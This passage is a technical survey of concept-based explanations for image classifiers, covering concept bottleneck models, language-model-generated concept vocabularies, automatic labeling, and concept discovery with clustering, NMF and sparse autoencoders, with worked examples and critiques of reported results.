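A beak that is large for a sparrow would be tiny for a pelican. A single "large beak" detector for all birds would apply one standard that is wrong for many species. Replacing it with "large for a sparrow" makes the concept clear, but then the model must classify the bird as a sparrow before it can score a concept meant to help identify it. This also requires a separate concept for every group of birds. The nearly perpendicular vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues found suggest that even "rock" or "bag" may correspond to different patterns in different collections.

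Some properties are relations between things. A lesion is asymmetrical if its two halves don't match, and a list of each half's properties doesn't show whether they do. Relations also make a vocabulary grow quickly, since six parts form 30 ordered pairs and 112 attributes form 12,432.

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, ask a large vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, to write down only the relations that matter for the question. This avoids having to list every relation in advance. Each relation has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "a cat", "stands on" and "moss-covered branch". An ordinary bottleneck might score the cat and the branch but not the relation between them. The model then answers from the relations without seeing the picture again, and gives more weight to those it rated as more important. Yamaguchi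 and Nishida acknowledge that such self-reported ratings are often poorly calibrated.

On a set of questions about photographs, the relations produced by one such model averaged 3.51 out of 5 for quality, compared with 1.65 for separate concepts. The gap was largest for relevance to the question (3.52 against 1.08), so the benefit may come partly from choosing better evidence, not only from describing relations.

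### What a low score means

When a photograph is too blurred to show whether a sparrow's chest is striped, the model's answer can depend on whether it scores the stripes as absent or unknown. In the earlier worked example, the model gave stripes a score of −1, which counted as evidence for Le Conte's sparrow and brought the total to −1. If it had used 0 for "can't tell", the total would have been 1 and the answer would have been Savannah sparrow.

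The ambiguity of a low score also affects explanations that rely on absence, such as "this is a living room because there is a couch and it is not outdoors". It affects corrections too, since a user who sets a score to zero may mean that the concept is absent, unlikely or of unknown status. Concept embedding models have a separate vector for absence, but Knab and colleagues consider the problem largely unexplored.

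Existing models may not detect when evidence for a concept is missing. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of a picture that contained a concept. Concept bottleneck models still gave values for concepts that were completely hidden. For a sparrow with a covered chest, a model might infer from the head and wings that the chest is striped. That could be a good guess about the bird, but a user would be wrong to read it as a description of what the picture shows.

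### Equally accurate models with different concepts

Even a vocabulary that meets all four demands doesn't determine which concepts a model will use. In CUB's species-level labels, each of the six sparrow features separates the two species perfectly. If two models received those labels as input, one could rely only on the chest stripes and the other only on the eyebrow, and both would always be right. With real photographs, they would fail on different birds. The explanation of either model would describe that model correctly, but it wouldn't show that the feature the model uses is the only one that separates the species.

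Rudin's Rashomon set, the collection of models that are about equally accurate on the same data, also exists for concept bottleneck models. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues find several of these models in a single training run by rewarding them for using different concepts. They report that their method produces more varied models than competing methods and uses much less memory. Having several models lets users choose one whose concepts they can check, or withhold a decision when a case is doubtful. But it doesn't identify which concepts cause a bird to belong to a species or a patient to be ill.

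### Text, recordings and scans

Photographs are relatively easy because they contain objects with visible parts that already have names. Most of the papers in the survey by Knab and colleagues use images, while only two use time series, which are measurements recorded over time, and three use video. Knab and colleagues note that color has no counterpart in a time series. For a heartbeat recording, someone has to decide whether a concept describes the shape of one beat, the gap between beats or a trend over several minutes. In a three-dimensional medical scan, a growth can extend through many slices, and the property a doctor would name may not be visible in any single slice.

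Text is made of words that people understand, but the right unit for a concept is still unclear. Yeh and colleagues explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative by cutting each review into ten-word fragments and finding four concepts in them. The concepts had a completeness of 0.97 and affected the predictions as expected. For example, when they added five fragments typical of the most critical concept to the end of every review, the average score for a positive review fell from 0.516 to 0.103.

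Two of the four concepts are easy to name because one contains harsh criticism and the other contains praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful". A third is much vaguer. Its typical fragments include "male because marie has a crush on her attractive", and Yeh and colleagues say only that it seems to discuss the plot. This third concept still contributed more to completeness than the concept for praise, with a Shapley value of 0.174 compared with 0.141.

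## Asking language models for the concepts

Most tasks lack attribute labels like CUB's. A language model can list concepts instead, and CLIP can score the training photographs against them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines these steps to turn a trained image network into a concept bottleneck model. The method requires class names and photographs labeled by class, but no human concept labels.

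### Prompts, answers and filters

For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues used three prompts to ask OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most for recognizing the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses, such as "bird" for a sparrow. For CUB they used only the first prompt, which for one species would read "List the most important features for recognizing something as a 'Savannah sparrow'". Two worked examples come before this prompt so that GPT-3 copies their format. The one for a goldfish includes "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". The researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers because GPT-3 can answer differently each time.

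Five filters clean the raw answers. The table gives an example of what each filter should catch. The first is a phrase GPT-3 gave for sparrows in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), and the others are invented.

| Answer | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| brown head with white stripes | It stays |
| a small streaked bird of open, grassy fields | Removed: longer than 30 characters |
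| a sparrow | Removed: too similar to the class name |
| a streaky chest | Removed: too similar to "a striped chest", which is already on the list |
| a notched tail | Removed: CLIP gives it low scores on all the training photographs |
| pink legs | Removed: the finished model can't reproduce CLIP's scores for it |
| a thin, buzzing song | Removed for low CLIP scores, if CLIP behaves as hoped |

The two similarity filters compare phrases by cosine similarity, using CLIP's text network and a second text model. The cut-off is 0.85 for similarity to class names and 0.9 for similarity to other concepts. The next filter averages a phrase's five highest CLIP scores in the training set and removes the phrase if the average is too low. Oikarinen and colleagues set this cut-off separately for different datasets and chose most of the cut-offs by trial and error.

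For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the filters reduced 177 phrases to 142. They removed "a cat" and "animal" because they were too close to class names, and "a street" because "a road" was already there. But the low-score filter also removed "legs" and "long legs", and the last filter removed "a wheel". CIFAR-10 has many photographs of horses, deer and cars, so legs and wheels certainly appear in them. The filters test whether CLIP responds to a phrase, not whether the photographs show what it describes.

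### Fitting the two stages

In the concept layer, each concept score is a weighted sum of the original network's activation. Training adjusts the weights until a concept's scores across the training photographs follow CLIP's scores for the phrase. The measure of agreement is

sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

where q lists the concept's scores for all the photographs and p lists CLIP's. Both lists are first rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry. Cubing makes the strongest examples dominate. A photograph that is two standard deviations above average on both lists adds 2³ × 2³ = 64 to the dot product, while one that is one standard deviation above average adds 1. The last filter drops any concept whose agreement on held-out photographs is below 0.45.

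Oikarinen and colleagues penalized the weights of the linear class predictor, as in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, and tuned the penalty to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. In their model for ImageNet, a citrus-fruit concept counts toward both "orange" and "lemon", and color concepts separate the two. Because they could read the weights, they could also edit them. Five edits, which changed ten weights in all, corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

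### Selecting phrases by discrimination and coverage

Yang and colleagues start from a larger pool in their method, LaBo. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model splits them into short phrases. After deleting class names, LaBo picks a fixed number of phrases per class, C, from that class's candidates, S, so as to maximize

α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the phrases c in C and favors phrases that distinguish between classes. To compute D(c), LaBo averages CLIP's score for the phrase over each class's training photographs, then divides each average by their total to get that class's share. D(c) is the sum of share × log(share) over the classes. With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33 and equal shares give −0.69, so a phrase that mostly matches one class has a higher D(c).

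The second sum rewards coverage by adding, for every candidate s in S, its similarity φ to the closest selected phrase. Suppose the candidates are "striped chest", "streaked breast" and "pink legs", where the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third. Selecting both chest phrases gives 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3, while selecting "striped chest" and "pink legs" gives 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. LaBo builds the list one phrase at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most. For functions like this one, the result is provably within a constant factor of the best possible total.

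LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly instead of training a concept layer. Its linear class predictor starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases written for that class.

### Accuracy then and now

Oikarinen and colleagues' model was between 2.4 and 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks on five datasets. It identified 74.3% of the CUB birds correctly, against 76.7% for the ordinary network, and 72.0% of the ImageNet photographs, against 76.1%. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image activations. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was much more accurate with one training photograph per class (63.4% against 51.7%) and slightly less accurate with the full training sets (85.7% against 87.4%).

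Accuracy on birds has hardly changed since. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured 63.4% for LaBo on CUB, 74.4% for a 2024 method that adds an object detector, and 75.5% for their own. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2023 figures, because the underlying networks differ. The pipeline is still in use. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a version of it to chest X-rays, with the newer language model GPT-4o, a CLIP model trained on medical images, and a limit of 50 characters per phrase.

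High accuracy is poor evidence that the phrases mean what they should. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off all the concept filters for CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 86%, but the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car". When they asked GPT-3 for a new ImageNet vocabulary, accuracy again barely changed, but the explanations for some photographs differed considerably. Their bird network had already learned to identify bird species before they added any concepts.

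For each of 4,505 ImageNet concepts, three paid online workers looked at the ten highest-scoring photographs and rated whether the concept phrase described them. The workers agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for automatically named units of an ordinary network. This is encouraging, but checking only a detector's ten best matches out of thousands of photographs is the easiest way to test it.

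### Where the phrases fail

Some phrases are true of a class but can't be seen in a photograph. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists phrases that survived the filters in published bird vocabularies, including "loud, rasping voice" from the label-free model and "song is a trill" from LaBo. The score for such a phrase comes from something else in the picture, so when the phrase has a large weight, the reader can't tell what the classifier is relying on. Other phrases have nothing to do with birds, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a mineral. Ambiguous names cause some of these errors. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the flower called bird of paradise, it described birds.

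Phrases can also describe visible features but be too general. Each prompt covers only one class, so the language model isn't asked how a Savannah sparrow differs from a Le Conte's sparrow, and "streaked brown feathers" describes both. Oikarinen and colleagues traced some of their model's ImageNet errors to this problem, including a barn spider misclassified as a European garden spider. They note that two snake species may differ only in fine patterns that are hard to put into words. LaBo's discrimination score helps only when CLIP can detect the difference between the classes.

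A very long vocabulary compensates for vague phrases but is harder to read. LaBo used at least 2,000 phrases for CUB. When Debole and colleagues restricted LaBo and similar models to CUB's 112 attributes, the models identified birds less accurately than in the original papers. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long list preserves information about the class even if its phrases mean little, as happens with bottlenecks of random words.

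The remaining problem is detecting the concepts in images. "White throat" is visible and specific, but CLIP compares the phrase with the whole image, and the throat is a small part of it. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their method works best where CLIP works well, and recommend using human labels, when they are available, in specialized fields such as medicine.

### Automatic labels against human labels

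To measure the problem, Debole and colleagues compared automatic labels with the existing labels in three collections: computer-drawn shapes, celebrity faces and CUB. They tested CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA. Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes, and LLaVA is a vision-language model that they asked about one concept at a time. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the concepts actually present that the model found.

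| Model | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The shapes involve very simple concepts, such as a red wall or a cube. Debole and colleagues think the models failed on them because the drawings look so unlike ordinary photographs.

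The good results for birds may be misleading. The question to LLaVA began by naming the species, and CUB's labels describe the species, so LLaVA could have answered from general knowledge without finding the feature in the picture. The detector may have had similar help, because in Li and Huai's version of the detector step it searches only for concepts listed for the photograph's true class. That restriction alone would produce good agreement. On the other hand, a model that correctly reported that a feature was hidden would be marked wrong under these species-level labels.

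Poor concept labels did not always lead to wrong classes. On the shapes, where the task was to say whether a picture contained a red pill-shaped object, the label-free model had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a concept bottleneck model trained on correct concept labels. These scores alone would not reveal that the label-free model's concepts were mostly wrong.

Debole and colleagues left out larger vision-language models, which might label pictures better but cost more to run on a whole training set. The repairs described next also rely on fairly small models, so it is unclear how well the best current systems would label pictures.

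### Checking concepts with an object detector

In *VLG-CBM* (2024), Srivastava, Yan and Weng replaced CLIP's whole-image score with an object detector, Grounding DINO. The detector draws a box for each phrase it finds in the image and gives the box a confidence value. The method discards low-confidence boxes and labels a concept as present if any box for it remains. It can also add the cropped boxes to the training images, which encourages the model to recognize a concept apart from its background.

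*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) compared the three automatic methods on fixed vocabularies with known labels. On the bird dataset CUB, the detector had a concept F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.48 for the label-free model and 0.56 for LaBo, but its class F1 score was lower than the label-free model's (0.60 against 0.67). Its concept scores were slightly worse than both other methods' on shapes and faces, and all three methods scored 0.42 on skin lesions.

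Debole and colleagues found "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the bird concepts in VLG-CBM's published vocabulary. A detector should reject sounds like the caw, since there is nothing to draw a box around.

### Quantifying the uncertainty of the labels

Li and Huai keep the detector but choose its confidence cut-off more carefully. They label a concept as present if its box has a confidence of at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, they would label "striped chest" as present at confidence 0.8, but not "yellow eyes" at 0.3.

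To choose λ, they define three losses for the phrases that remain on a photograph. One is lower if the phrases match the photograph well compared with the phrases of other classes. Another is lower if every candidate phrase for the class has a close relative among those that remain. The third is lower if the remaining phrases differ from each other. For each loss, the user sets a limit a, and the method finds the smallest λ for which the average loss on N held-out photographs is at most

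a − (1 − a)/N

With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 photographs, the average must not exceed 0.1992. The largest of the three values of λ then applies to every photograph. The small reduction from 0.2 to 0.1992 guarantees that the expected loss on a new photograph stays within the limit, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the held-out ones. This technique belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction.

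Some concepts become rare after this selection, so Li and Huai cut a patch showing a rare concept from one photograph and paste it into another, where it doesn't cover any concept they have kept.

On CUB, the full method was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than VLG-CBM, and it raised accuracy on the worst species from 20% to 25%. Without the pasted patches, worst-species accuracy stayed at 20%, so that gain came from the pasting rather than the new cut-off.

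The guarantee is weaker than the phrase "uncertainty of the labels" suggests. The losses compare phrases with one another and with CLIP's representation of the photograph, and Li and Huai did not check the labels against human ones. Adding a phrase to the set, even a false one, cannot raise any of the losses. Li and Huai credit the first loss with removing "yellow eyes" from an example photograph, but under their rule only the detector's confidence can remove a phrase.

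The printed formula for the first loss is probably not the one Li and Huai used. It is 1 minus the ratio of the remaining phrases' total similarity to the total similarity of all phrases for all other classes. If each of CUB's 200 species had ten phrases of about equal similarity, keeping all ten for one species would give a loss of 1 − 10/1,990, or about 0.995, but Li and Huai report losses of 0.7 or less on every dataset.

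### Adding a few human labels

*Concepts Worth Having* instead returns to human labels, but for only 340 photographs per dataset. Debole and colleagues reason that CLIP may place similar pictures close together even when it matches pictures to phrases badly, so a few correct labels could be extended to nearby pictures.

For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of a new photograph from the labeled ones, giving nearby ones more influence. In the simplest form, a labeled photograph at distance d has influence exp(−d²/2ρ²), where the fitted number ρ sets how quickly influence fades. With ρ = 1, the influence is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. If no labeled photograph is close, the estimate is uncertain, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts a person should label next. A linear class predictor then learns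 from the estimated scores for the whole training set.

The table gives the F1 scores for birds and skin lesions. "Hybrid" is the new method, used with either CLIP or DINO, an image network trained on pictures without text.

| Model | Photographs with human labels | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Skin: concepts | Skin: malignant or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | none | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
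| Ordinary bottleneck | 340 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Hybrid with CLIP | 340 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid with DINO | 340 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | all | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The hybrid's scores are also much better calibrated, so a concept it rates at 80% is present about 80% of the time. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets, while the other methods compared ranged from 0.14 to 0.89. Better calibration helps users decide which scores to correct.

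The skin results are weaker evidence about concepts than they seem, because the seven "concepts" are types of lesion, and each lesion has exactly one type. Naming the type is already a diagnosis. It almost settles whether the lesion is malignant or benign, but it doesn't give a doctor any of the visible signs behind the diagnosis.

For birds, the hybrid with DINO did better than a bottleneck trained on every available label. The hybrid didn't have more labels, so much of its advantage probably comes from a stronger image network. Debole and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier for each concept to the same DINO activations, and on faces and skin lesions it did as well as the Gaussian processes or slightly better. The highest bird scores in the table didn't depend on a language model or CLIP, because people chose the 112 attributes and labeled the 340 photographs.

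## Finding concepts in a classifier's activations

A method that starts from a list of named concepts will not reveal that a network recognizes basketball pictures by the players' jerseys if jerseys are not on the list. The alternative is to look for recurring patterns in the network's activations first and name them afterwards.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE. It explains one class of a trained image classifier in four steps:

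1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments of neighboring pixels that look alike. The coarse cuts tend to capture whole objects, and the fine ones textures.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the remaining area with gray, and record the segment's activation at a late layer.
3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster center and moves each center to the average of its points until little changes. Keep the 40 segments closest to each center, and drop clusters whose segments come from only a few pictures.
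4. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of example pictures for one concept, and compute its TCAV score for the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception v3. The lettering on police vans was important for recognizing them, but the asphalt underneath was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training pictures for that class and found a jersey in 48.

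They then pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This is stronger evidence than a TCAV score because it concerns the network's actual answer. It shows that the segments are enough for the network to recognize these classes, but the network may also use other evidence in ordinary pictures.

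Thirty people tested whether the clusters made sense. When they picked the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labeled concepts. The test was fairly easy, since ACE keeps only the segments nearest each cluster's center. When participants were asked to describe a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

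ACE can also return several concepts that people would regard as one. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues don't know whether the network represents them differently or the clusters should be merged.

### Splitting activations into non-negative parts

ACE has to put each segment into a single cluster, even one that shows both a striped chest and grass, and the gray filling around a segment may distort its activation. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) avoid both problems by using rectangular crops, which need no filling, and letting each crop contain several concepts. They take the crops from all pictures that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels.

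Suppose there are n crops and each activation has p numbers, none of them negative. CRAFT stacks the activations into a matrix A with n rows and p columns. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries, U and W, that minimize

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. The technique is called non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF.

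For example, let the direction for stripes be (2, 0, 1) and the direction for grass be (0, 1, 1). A crop with the activation (4, 3, 5) contains 2 units of stripes and 3 of grass, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5). Concepts add to one another and never cancel, which tends to produce recognizable parts.

CRAFT measures a concept's importance by changing how much of it is present. It multiplies each concept's scores by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the remaining layers. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

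Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | M₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

where Y is the class score and M₋ᵢ stands for all the random multipliers except the one for concept i. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can still change. If the class score were 3M₁ + M₂, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. If it were M₁ × M₂, each concept would get 4/7. The indices then add up to more than 1, because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

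A Sobol index can detect influence that a derivative misses. In the earlier example, the zebra score stops rising after five stripes, so the derivative is zero at eight stripes, but scaling the stripes down toward nothing lowers the score. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the rebuilt activations of more than 100,000 pictures in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with a TCAV ranking. However, some of these altered activations may be unlike those of any real picture.

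If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can split it into finer concepts by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeating the factorization on them at an earlier layer. In a test that asked people to pick the odd one out of five crops, 37 people without expertise in computer vision were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the finer ones. For 36 machine-learning experts, the rise from 70% to 75% was not statistically significant.

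CRAFT also produces a heatmap showing where each concept occurs in the picture. One network misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced this prediction were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

In the main user test, participants studied pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures. The table gives their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanation helped people predict the network's answers. The saliency map is the plain gradient, and GradCAM is the coarser map from a late layer.

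| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT clearly helped on the husky task, which used a biased classifier. Users averaged 94% accuracy with CRAFT and 62% without any explanation. On the leaf task, where the leaves are hard for non-experts to tell apart, CRAFT's lead over a plain saliency map was negligible. On the fox task, where the aim was to understand complicated mistakes, users were right 52% of the time with CRAFT and 60% without an explanation, and none of the other methods beat having no explanation either.

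### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may represent more concepts than it has entries, by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore learns many more directions than the activation has numbers, but uses only a few of them for any one input. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activation v into a long list of feature scores z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

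z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute scores. A larger λ pushes more scores to zero.

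A hypothetical SAE has three features and takes activations of two numbers. It subtracts the offset (1, 1) from the activation (4, 6), so the encoder receives (3, 5).

| Feature | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Score | Direction | Score × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.8 | 5.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3.48, 4.64) |

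Adding the offset back gives (4.48, 5.64), with a squared error of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. At λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.36 + 0.2 × 5.8 = 1.52. The scores (3, 5, 0) use two features and rebuild the activation exactly, but their loss is higher, at 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. At λ = 0.1, the two-feature scores have the lower loss, 0.8 compared with 0.94. The weight λ therefore determines whether training pushes the scores toward an approximate reconstruction from one feature or an exact one from two. Many current versions, known as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the largest scores and set the rest to zero.

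Kulkarni and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on 1,024-entry activation vectors from one layer of CLIP's image network. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examined DINOv2, an image network trained without labels that can serve as the lower part of a classifier. Among 16,000 features, they found one that responds to barbers but not to their customers, and another that responds to the shadows of dogs. A list of concepts written in advance would probably include neither.

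### One problem with different constraints

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders look quite different, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that all three solve the same problem. Each looks for scores U and directions W that minimize

‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The directions form a dictionary, and the task is called dictionary learning. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and W. The table includes principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique that some concept methods use. The measurements come from one layer of ResNet-50, a common photo classifier, and are averaged over ten classes. Instability is how much the directions differ when the method runs on different subsets of the pictures.

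| Method | Constraint | Relative error | Scores equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | One score per input is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF (CRAFT) | No negative scores or directions | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| PCA | Directions at right angles to each other | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes the scores, and few are nonzero | – | – | – |

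K-means has the tightest constraint and the largest error. With (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) as its cluster centers, it would have to represent the crop of stripes and grass by (2, 0, 1) alone, with a squared error of 29. PCA rebuilds activations best, but it finds directions along which the pictures vary, so it can miss a dog's head if every picture shows one. Its rebuilt activations can also have negative entries that the network could never produce.

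Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations with a small error while using few active features. With 2,000 directions on DINOv2 and about 90% of the scores at zero, a TopK SAE explained 89.5% of the variation in the activations, compared with 67.4% for Semi-NMF, a version of NMF that allows negative entries in the directions. SAEs also train in small batches, so they can handle far more data.

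The common framework separates finding concepts from measuring their importance, so a Sobol index or a TCAV score can be used with any dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applies the framework beyond concept discovery, to concept bottleneck models with non-negative scores. But directions that reconstruct activations well may still mean nothing to people, because none of the constraints requires them to be interpretable. Someone still has to work out what each direction represents.

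### Naming units by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of a network's existing units. In an image network, a unit typically produces a small grid of values, one for each region of the picture. Bau and colleagues ran the network on the Broden collection, whose labels mostly mark the exact pixels that show a concept. For each unit, they highlighted the regions where its value was in its top 0.5%. They compared these with the labeled regions for every concept by computing

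IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

with both counts summed over the pictures. If a unit's highlights cover 1,000 pixels, the "chest" labels cover 2,000 and 300 pixels are in both, the result is 300/2,700, or 0.11. A unit takes the name of its best-matching concept if the value exceeds 0.04. This is a lenient cut-off, since two regions of equal size pass when they share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many units get names but not how networks rank against each other.

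Paid online workers looked at the 15 pictures that activated each unit most and judged whether the unit's name described them. In the highest of the five layers tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These rates cover only units that people had already found interpretable (194 of 256 in the highest layer). Some automatic names described the right regions in the wrong terms, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

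Bau and colleagues also compared single units with arbitrary directions in activation space. They rotated one layer's activation space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore match named concepts much more often than arbitrary directions do, which may explain why learned features are not always a large improvement over single units. In *Line of Sight* (2025), people graded SAE features from a vision-language model as only slightly more interpretable than its single units.

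### Names from a language model

Network Dissection can't name a unit for a concept that Broden lacks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) relaxed this limit by using CLIP to match units to words from a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. Newer methods don't need a list. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, train an SAE on CLIP's image activations and pick the pictures that score highest on each feature. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes what identifies each picture's class. A language model then condenses the descriptions into candidate names and rates them.

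Gong and colleagues tell the language model to give high ratings only to names that describe something visible, help distinguish the classes and don't refer to shortcuts such as the background, and they discard the rest. This is sensible for their aim of choosing the vocabulary of a new classifier. But someone who wants to explain an existing network would lose some of the most useful findings, because the search might reveal that the network relies on the background. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that summarizing a small sample of pictures produces noisy names.

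*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adds a check on the descriptions given to units. A model receives up to five of the examples that activate a unit most strongly and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". It then receives new examples, some that activate the unit and some random ones, and classifies each by whether it fits the description. The F1 score of these classifications measures how well the description identifies examples that activate the unit. In early results, adding heatmaps to the images typically raised the score by about 0.2.

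### Where names go wrong

A single name can't describe a unit that responds to unrelated things. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) identify this as a weakness of methods that give each unit one description, and as a reason researchers have moved to SAE features. A model naming a feature can also choose a phrase vague enough to fit a mixed set of pictures. "Standing person in formal or distinctive clothing", a feature name in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), would fit a large share of photographs of people.

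A name based on the images that activate a feature most strongly may be wrong for images that activate it weakly. An SAE feature named "striped chest" after its top ten pictures might respond weakly to tree bark in hundreds of others, and those weak activations would still enter any calculation that uses the feature. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's activations into five ranges and looks for a description of each. With more ranges, the descriptions mostly repeated.

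Most tests of a unit's name miss both weak responses and pictures where the unit should respond but doesn't. Suppose a unit named "dog" responds only to golden retrievers. In a set of 1,000 pictures, 100 show dogs, and 10 of these show golden retrievers. All the pictures that activate the unit show dogs, so people who look only at those would judge the name perfect, even though the unit responds to just 10% of the dogs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore recommends scoring a name by its correlation with the unit's activations across all inputs, which is only 0.30 in this example. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) includes the study of label-free bottleneck models among those that measured, roughly, only the share of activating pictures that fit the name.

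Kulkarni and colleagues measured whether changing a feature has the effect its name suggests. They used CLIP-Dissect to name the 65,536 features of their sparse autoencoder and to score how well each name matched its feature. They then tested the features in LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image network. They gave it a plain white picture, set one feature to a fixed value, and asked for a one-word description. They rated a feature as more "steerable" the closer the answer was to its name.

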